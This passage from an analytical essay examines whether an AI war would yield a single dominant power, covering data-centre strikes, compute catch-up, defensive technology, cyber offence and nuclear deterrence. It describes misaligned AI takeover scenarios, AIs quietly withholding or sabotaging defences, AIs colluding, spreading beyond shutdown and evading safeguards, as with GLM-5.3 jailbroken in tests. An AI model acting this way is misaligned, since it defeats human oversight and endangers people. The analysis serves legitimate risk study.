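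On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Mark Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) in the trade magazine CRN. In Bahrain, it had "exhausted every option" for recovering whatever customers had not moved out in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered more than one zone and was worse than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

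More than six months after the first strikes, the whole Bahrain region was offline, and Amazon was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones. It said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months. The data may be permanently lost, but the sites could still reopen.

Meanwhile, most of the customers in the UAE had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI with copies of its weights on several continents could also resume work elsewhere.

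### Would a state or an AI rebuild faster?

Amazon had good reasons not to hurry repairs. Any building it repaired might be hit again, and the fighting in July showed that this danger was real. Amazon could also serve customers from elsewhere, and it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure around the world, so it could leave a damaged region closed for a long time without much harm to its business. A state that had lost most of its compute in a war would have far more reason to repair what it could, even under fire.

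A state could also remove delays that Amazon can't. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, built a financial model of data centres and found that the time needed to get one running affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Yet many projects wait a long time for permits and grid connections. A wartime government could cancel the permit requirements and take electricity from other users. A misaligned AI would ignore the permits if it controlled the grid or could make its own power.

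Some delays are physical, however, and neither orders nor intelligence can remove them quickly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found many essential data centre parts, made mostly or entirely in China, were on back order for several years. The report estimated that an attack on one critical component could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, and it expected China to delay shipments of repair parts. A government can have its orders filled first, but if the factory is in an enemy country or in ruins, it may have to build a new one.

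Amazon was also repairing its sites under much better conditions than the winner of a large AI war would have. It had plenty of money, its suppliers were intact, and almost all of its other data centres were still working. Even so, chip shortages threatened to slow the repairs. After a war that had destroyed fabs and ports, the winner might wait years for equipment that Amazon could order.

The Gulf strikes are therefore not a reliable guide to how many months another owner's site would stay closed. They do show, however, that a site can stay closed for a long time after fairly cheap attacks, especially if the owner expects more. This resembles the continuing attacks in the strike model more than the single blow. If a third party could keep hitting the winner's sites occasionally, the danger of further strikes might delay rebuilding as much as the damage itself. A misaligned AI might be harder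 to deter from rebuilding, since it would not need insurance or have to risk its workers' lives.

### Who gains from the delay?

A delay helps only if something changes before it ends. If the third parties are as far behind when the winner recovers as they were when the war ended, the winner has only had to wait. One way for the third parties to use the time is to catch up.

How long this takes depends on the gap and on how fast each side is growing. If the winner has W units of compute, the third party has B, and the third party doubles its compute every nine months while the winner's growth has stopped, it draws level after

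t = 9 × log₂(W/B)

months. If the winner is still growing, but doubles its compute only every 18 months, the third party needs twice as long.

| Winner's advantage in compute | Time to draw level if the winner has stopped growing | Time if the winner doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 4 to 1 | 18 months | 3 years |
| 10 to 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 100 to 1 | 5 years | 10 years |

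In the earlier example, a winner that salvages all of the loser's hardware has 140 units and the bystander has 70, so the bystander would catch up in nine months if the winner did not grow. A bystander with a tenth of the winner's compute would need nearly all of the three years that the strike model allows for a late attack, and the winner would have to make no progress during that time. A bystander with a hundredth would not catch up within the three years. Destruction therefore helps most when a third party is already fairly close behind the winner.

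Destroying chip fabs is the best way to delay the winner, but it can also keep the third party from catching up. If both buy chips from the same fabs, neither can grow and the winner keeps its advantage. China, for example, relies so heavily on imported Nvidia chips that it would damage its own AI programme by attacking the United States' chip supply, according to the strike model's author. The third party would do best if the winner's fabs stopped working and its own did not, but chip production is so concentrated that this may be impossible.

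Equal compute may not be enough either, since the winner might have much better software. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about one to two years. That is shorter than the two and a half years of hardware growth in the table, so a third party could catch up with the winner if the destruction lasted long enough. But the estimate describes the current US-China competition, where advances in one country soon reach the other. During an intelligence explosion, the winner might improve its software faster on its few surviving chips than the third party could with many more.

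The third party also has to survive until it catches up. A winner that sees a rival gaining on it might attack while it still has the advantage, although the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. A delay is therefore most useful if the war has also destroyed most of the winner's weapons, or if the third party can deter an attack.

The other way to use the time is for other countries to reach an agreement with the winner. A weakened winner needs parts, materials and perhaps food from them, so it has more reason to accept limits than it would after recovering. But it also has reason to promise whatever they ask and break its word once it is strong again. An agreement would have to change who controls the hardware before the winner recovers in order to be of lasting use. For example, the other countries could supply parts for the winner's fabs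 in return for permanent inspectors and a share of the chips.

The strike model's author doubts that time gained by bombing would help much with this. An attacked state would see the attacker as a threat to its survival, so it would probably move its AI research to scattered, hardened sites under military control, work on weapons first, and try to cheat on any inspections it had accepted under threat. Safety research would suffer for the same reason. After an AI war the winner might well be doing all this already, so further attacks might damage relations less. They would still make negotiation harder, especially if they had to continue for years to have any effect.

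If the winner is a misaligned AI, people might not have to match its compute. They could use the delay to cut the power to the data centres it holds, or to build an AI they could trust. Cutting the power might take only days if the AI still depended on human workers and people knew where its copies were running. Building a trustworthy AI could take much longer than the delay lasts, because people would have to solve the problem that produced the misaligned one, with fewer chips than they had before the war.

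## Can better defences stop one side from winning outright?

Better defences might keep any side from winning outright, or at least weaken the winner enough that bystanders could still resist it. Slowing the winner down, by contrast, helps after a war has already gone badly.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, argues for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 fills the countryside with factories and solar panels. When people get in its way in mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

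Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow sharply in this scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

### Protection against germs, hackers and persuasion

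Buterin estimates that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours, so that people can quarantine, could cut it a further threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by another factor of 1.5, for a total reduction of 18-fold. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough to stop measles from spreading, but a tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would not be enough.

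These figures are guesses. An AI might design a germ that spreads more easily than measles, or release it in so many places that it would hardly need to spread. Buterin's other proposal, sensors that constantly check for unfamiliar viruses, would make it harder to infect everyone before anyone noticed. He admits that his measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. But he doubts that either could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

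Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do a lot of damage. If developers had one too, they could search every program before releasing it and fix what they found. Some flaws would remain, because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do, and because companies won't spend much on securing unimportant features. Buterin thinks neither problem would let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive. He also wants chips that buyers can check for tampering.

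An AI might instead persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device, so they would have the help of a slightly weaker AI when facing a superhuman persuader. Protecting everyone this way within a few years would be difficult, but he thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

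These defences depend on Consensus-1 not already controlling the people or machines responsible for physical security everywhere. Buterin therefore wants local authorities to run their own defences, preferably with open-source technology. He also prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every attacker would require one power to run a worldwide surveillance system, which a strong AI could seize and turn against people. Such a system would also come close to being a singleton itself.

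### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous and that opposing open-source AI has become riskier. But he thinks protecting every potential victim is sometimes impractical. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned.

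In the scenario's worse ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal until it is too late, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin expects to install the filters, is also misaligned. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued in the comments that the defences would come from AIs, and the best AIs would all belong to the same coalition. If one defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

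Tom Davidson thought an AI that withheld good defences would risk exposing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI was holding back and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. He pointed out that OpenAI could put much more effort into preventing a concentration of power, and that outside experts could easily list good ideas it has not adopted. This has not convinced the public that the company is malicious, because people disagree about what it should be doing. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort to check, but remained more hopeful.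 Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought checking could have a substantial effect if the whole company took part, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation.

People may also fail to build defences they already know how to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, noted in the same discussion that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in protection against the next pandemic. He also asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

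These objections are strongest if every advanced AI is misaligned. If two governments are fighting with AI that obeys them, each has good reason to build real defences, and its AI would not sabotage those defences. The remaining problem is whether the weaker side can build them in time.

### How far behind can a defender be?

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI could defeat any particular plan if it prepared carefully. But he fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a plan it had missed or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even during an intelligence explosion. At least one of their AIs would also have to be aligned, and he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

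Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems manageable, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build the robots and weapons for an attack. A defender needs 24 months to install its protections but starts six months later because its AI is that far behind. It finishes after 30 months, six months before the leader. If AI speeds up construction equally on both sides while the defender's AI stays six months behind, that margin shrinks, and at double the speed it disappears.

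| Speed of construction | Attacker is ready after | Defender is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 months | 30 months |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 18 months |
| Three times as fast | 12 months | 14 months |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how quickly AI can build things, which also divided Davidson and Kokotajlo on economic growth. If the defender could catch up faster as everything else sped up, six months would be too pessimistic.

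Slow construction helps the defender against an army of robots, which takes a long time to build. It can hurt the defender against a germ, because a small laboratory could make one, while the filters and lamps have to go into millions of buildings. Hacking and persuasion require hardly any construction, so slow building does little to delay them. Davidson's argument works best if the leader can't win without a large industrial build-up, and if governments start on the slowest defences before they know whether they will need them.

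In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Buterin himself had doubted that rivals would stay close. He argued, as Davidson does about economies, that a small lead widens if growth keeps speeding up. In the worst case, one developer suddenly discovers something like a way to multiply its compute by 100, then uses it to find every other improvement first. In his essay, he likewise says that defence is unrealistic when one actor is very far ahead, which is why he wants the technology to spread.

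### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a surprise attack from winning a war. He accepts that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden and total victory, and suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in AI 2027. But even if nobody could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat the huge force of robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China.

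France would only have to stay independent to prevent a singleton, but it might not manage that for long against an opponent whose economy was growing much faster. If the defence held for two years while the attacker's forces grew tenfold, it might only have delayed defeat. Static defences work best when the attacker has stopped growing or another power can help the defender.

Finnveden suggested that a country could divide its forces so that no single AI controlled them all. He doubted that local police could match a national army, but thought a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo thought the US government in his scenario would refuse because dividing its forces would slow it in its race with China, it would already trust the leading company's AI, and that AI would be very good at lobbying. Even with separate suppliers, the AIs might all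 be misaligned and work together.

A real government might behave differently, especially if it did not yet trust any one company. Armies already accept some inefficiency to avoid depending on one supplier. But the government would have to divide its forces before the most capable AI gained influence over how it organised them.

### How close are AI developers now?

Judging by the models they have released, the leading companies are now close enough to meet Kokotajlo's three-month condition. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on an index of general ability in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly weaker Anthropic model. In November, Anthropic set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2.

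Rivals that can buy or build a closed model may not be able to count on it in a war, because the company could withdraw access or lose the data centres that run it. A defender can keep using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, for as long as it has chips and electricity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

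The gap changes with every release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but 93 days behind by 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

Defenders appear to be further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June,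 in three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

These comparisons leave out models that companies keep private, so the real gap may be larger. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, but gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities arrived five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their estimate fits the independent ones. If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, outsiders could not have measured its lead.

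A gap of three to seven months falls within the range that Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about. But it comes from a time when AI still depends heavily on human researchers and companies sell their best models soon after making them. The same gap could matter far more during an intelligence explosion, as Davidson has accepted, and the leader might then stop selling its models. In most countries, defenders would also have fewer chips than the leader, so they could run fewer copies of whatever model they had.

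The data also don't measure whether any of these models would be loyal in a war. An open-weight model belongs to whoever downloads it, but its owner can't easily check whether it has goals of its own. Attackers can download it too. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

### Does AI help hackers or defenders more?

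Buterin expects developers to find flaws before attackers do. AI has become very good at finding flaws, but fixing them has been much slower. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, the best models found under 20 percent at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets security researchers use its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. They had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had listed 7,349 of these in its public register. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 5,276 of the listed findings as real and distinct flaws. The register marked 217 as fixed, which is about 4 percent of the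 confirmed flaws and 0.6 percent of all findings. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, according to Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

The register makes defenders look slower than they are. It covers only open-source software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, twice the number of fixes in the register, and attackers had used only two of them. Large companies are also speeding up. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

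Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer people to help them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he checked, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by early October, and the company said a shortage of human reviewers was holding it back.

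AI could take over more of this work, but it can't yet be trusted to repair difficult flaws alone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six serious, complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program worked. Sometimes their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Companies have released better models since, and six hard cases are weak evidence of how well AI handles routine repairs.

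Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of compute for each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. An open-weight model months behind the leader could therefore beat a slow update process. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a wave of serious flaws in October 2026 strained the people who respond to cyberattacks.

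These problems may be temporary. Old software contains decades of flaws, and once developers have fixed them and check all new code with AI, attackers may find far fewer. Buterin's prediction is about that later state, so the Glasswing figures don't refute it. But a war could start before defenders reach that state.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI might change each. Lohn found no single answer. AI can strengthen old code and help small organisations that can't afford security experts, but it also produces more software to protect, and AI systems are easy to deceive. Lohn notes that even before AI, writing a fix was rarely the slowest step. Organisations take much longer to install fixes, because an update may interrupt their work or break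 something else. He calls these judgements preliminary, and published them before Mythos.

Lohn points out that defenders can run large AIs on their own hardware, whereas an attacker inside their network must use a small one or exchange data with a distant server without being noticed. The owner of a data centre therefore starts with an advantage over an AI trying to break in, provided the owner uses some of the chips for defence.

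Lohn also warns that many systems could fail at once if a few AIs wrote most of the world's software and repeated the same mistakes. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of 20 equal data centres. If each runs different software and the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of capturing at least half of them. If they all run the same software and one flaw gives access to all of them, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing all 20. The attacker captures two data centres on average in both cases, but has a real chance of capturing everything only in the second. Varied software would therefore do more to prevent a singleton than its effect on the average loss suggests. Developers could tell their AIs to vary the code they write, although varied systems cost more to maintain.

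As a last resort, defenders can disconnect a system from the network. A disconnected data centre can still run a model for people on site, and an enemy would need soldiers, robots or an accomplice to capture it. This makes it harder to seize the hardware intact through a cyberattack, which is the easiest way to salvage it. But modern economies depend on their networks, and Lohn points out that shutting services down for fear of an attack can do as much harm as the attack itself.

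### Spreading out and hardening data centres

Good software won't protect a data centre from missiles, as the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed. A country can limit the damage by spreading its chips over more places. Suppose its 80 units are spread evenly over 20 data centres, and an enemy has enough missiles to destroy ten of them. The country would lose 40 units. If the same chips were spread over 200 sites, and each site still took as many missiles to destroy, it would lose only four.

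Germany did something similar with its aircraft factories in 1944. After Allied bombers hit the main plants, it moved production into many smaller workshops, and output kept rising until the autumn. But the workshops depended on railways to bring the parts together, and the Allies bombed the railways too. Many finished aircraft also stayed on the ground for lack of fuel. Small data centres could likewise survive an attack but stand idle because the power grid had failed.

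Dispersal also has drawbacks in peacetime. Each site needs its own power supply, cooling, repair staff and guards. Training a large model becomes harder too, because chips at different sites have to keep exchanging updates to it. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each takes up two bytes, a full exchange is two terabytes. That takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and ordinary training requires thousands of exchanges. Developers can use faster connections or exchange data less often, but they still lose some efficiency.

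Running a finished model is much easier to spread across many sites than training one, because separate copies rarely need to exchange as much data. A country could train its models in a few large data centres in peacetime and keep enough chips elsewhere to run them in a war. If it lost the large sites, it could still fight and plan, but it could no longer improve its models as fast.

Hardening a site means making it harder to destroy, for instance with thicker walls, air defences or an underground hall. This protects the chips better than the equipment that keeps them running. A 100-megawatt data centre must release about 100 megawatts of heat outside, so at least part of its cooling system is usually exposed. Its power lines are exposed too, unless the site makes its own electricity, in which case its generators need fuel.

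Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of when hardening is worth the money. In the running example, a side with 100 units attacks one with 80 and wins with 60 left. Suppose each of the defender's units could have been built to take twice as many shots to destroy, but cost 20 percent more. With the same budget, the defender would have about 67 units instead of 80. It would still lose, but the attacker would have only about 33 units left.

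That would leave the winner far weaker than the bystander with 70. The winner would have to salvage 55 percent of the loser's hardware to catch up, instead of an eighth. If hardening added less than about 13 percent to the cost, the defender would win. Real battles don't follow the square law closely, but the example shows how a defence can prevent a singleton even when the defender loses.

To stop one side from winning outright, defences have to protect a side that stays at home better than one that attacks. If both sides made their units twice as hard to destroy at the same cost, the fight would last longer, but the larger side would still finish with 60 percent of the units it could afford. Air defences around data centres might give the defender this advantage, because an attacker has to send its drones beyond its own air defences.

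Hardening can also backfire if the defender loses anyway. A bunker that protects chips from missiles also preserves them for whoever captures it, which makes the site more valuable to capture. It then protects the winner from bystanders that want to delay its recovery. A government that hardens a site would therefore need a way to destroy or lock the chips from the inside, which carries its own risks.

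Dispersing and hardening data centres makes sense for states that fear one another, but it could deprive people of their simplest defence against a misaligned AI, which is to switch it off. This is easy if the AI runs in a few large data centres on the public grid and people notice the danger in time. The worst case is an AI that runs in hundreds of hardened sites with their own power supplies.

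## Could nuclear threats or a settlement stop the war before one side wins everything?

A country that can't protect its data centres might still avoid total defeat if it can destroy the winning side's cities with nuclear weapons. These weapons have given governments a reason not to push one another too far since the early Cold War. If that deterrent still worked in an AI war, the winning side would have to stop short of ruling everyone, and a losing country might be able to bargain for its survival.

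The threat depends on a second strike, which means hitting back after a nuclear attack. An attacker could prevent one by destroying all of its enemy's weapons first, cutting the links between the enemy's leaders and their forces, or shooting down any missiles that survive.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or perhaps a few months in a rapid intelligence explosion. He compares such a lead to the one in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with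 technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could win without destroying every tank. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of its nuclear weapons.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will make this possible soon. They wrote about it in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* and discussed the parts of a nuclear arsenal in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest part to find. Radar barely works underwater, the ocean distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would have to find them all at once, because each can carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines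 at sea and AI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one survives.

Russia and China also have missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI could help a lot in finding them, since satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. But the defender can respond with nets over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI. Missile defence is harder still, because it has to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from cheap decoys in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

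An attacker could also target the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to threaten these through cyberattacks, since the deepest bunkers would survive even a direct hit. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, replies that governments can keep these systems disconnected from outside networks, and that more exotic attacks would probably still leave some warheads usable, perhaps dozens. Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders have a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and it may order them to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

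The political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a country without AGI can still deliver a nuclear weapon in many ways, including smuggling it into an enemy's city in advance. Invading such a country would therefore be dangerous however good the invader's drones were. AI might even make weapons easier to hide. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also from Perry World House, describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could work as a "fog of war machine", deceiving an attacker about where the weapons are.

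The best recent case for Aschenbrenner's side is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors would win. The leader in AI could also afford radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

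Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the evidence better supports a smaller saving. It comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only twofold or threefold. For a tenfold cut, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale points out that some of this cost is also office work, and that a $100,000 navigation sensor may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But the companies would still have to pay for metal, fuel and technicians.

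How certain would an attacker have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from the strike itself. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 1,020. That minimum falls to about 122 at 90 percent and about 20 at 99 percent. AI could therefore make a strike much more tempting without making it certain to succeed. But if the attacker considered retaliation 100 times worse, it would need 99 percent confidence to strike for a prize of 1,020.

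The formula treats all retaliation as equally bad, which strategists dispute. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. US policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A ruthless winner might accept losing two cities in return for permanent rule. But it could not test its plan beforehand, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI to have located all of China's weapons.

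Both sides agree that speed matters. Countries need time to build decoys, move launchers and repair their command systems, and an intelligence explosion might leave them too little. They would see the leader building a worldwide network of underwater sensors, but they might get no warning if an AI suddenly got much better at interpreting existing satellite images.

### What would a nuclear threat protect?

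If deterrence holds, a nuclear power could stay independent even if the winner had far more compute. In the running example, a nuclear-armed bystander would not need 70 units of compute to stop a winner with 60, or even one with 140. The winner would not be a singleton, at least until it found a way to disarm the bystander. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes.

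Countries without nuclear weapons would get much less protection. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities to defend Ukraine. A state with much better AI could therefore win wars against its rivals' friends and take over the fabs and data centres in those countries.

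It is also unclear whether a government would threaten nuclear war to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which upsets the nuclear balance, from an advantage that lets a state subdue others while leaving that balance intact. A cyberattack that took over data centres might kill nobody, and the victim might not be sure who did it, so a threat to answer with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. Nuclear weapons may therefore be least able to deter the kind of attack that captures the most working hardware.

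Efforts to keep deterrence working could be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to consider giving more officers the authority to launch, copying the Dead Hand, or threatening to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Each of these would make an accidental war more likely. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the mere impression that an enemy could find and destroy a country's weapons might undermine deterrence.

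### An enemy with no cities to lose

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the enemy values. A misaligned AI has no population to protect, so the usual threat to destroy cities doesn't work against it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that the AI's data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them could kill many people. The AI could threaten those people as easily as any state.

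The AI would still have something to lose, because it needs chips and electricity. A nuclear explosion high above a continent could damage both over a huge area, which Delaney estimates would set AI development back by years. An AI that ran in a few known places and depended on human power workers might well take such a threat seriously. But the explosion would also leave millions of people without power, so a government might hesitate to carry out the threat. If the AI had copies on other continents and its own factories, the government could suffer terrible harm and leave the AI mostly intact.

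People and AIs might also find it hard to limit a war once it started. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

Human enemies have often reached this level of confidence without a formal agreement by using obvious stopping points, such as a border, a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when both sides have the same thing to protect, but an AI may have no civilians, no territory and no prisoners to exchange.

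Goldstein suggests that people could publish a price list, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, that matches each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. If the AI destroyed a city, people would destroy the matching cluster. This would deter only an AI that cared about its computers and could not copy itself elsewhere first. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. The territory would give people a known target, but it would also give the AI a place to build weapons.

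### Stopping a rival before it wins

Nuclear weapons might not work against a superintelligence, so governments could try to stop their rivals from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build a superintelligence would sabotage the project, first by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. Since the rival could expect this, it would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in roughly this position.

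Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three premises, using China and the United States as his example. For each premise, he assumes the earlier ones are true.

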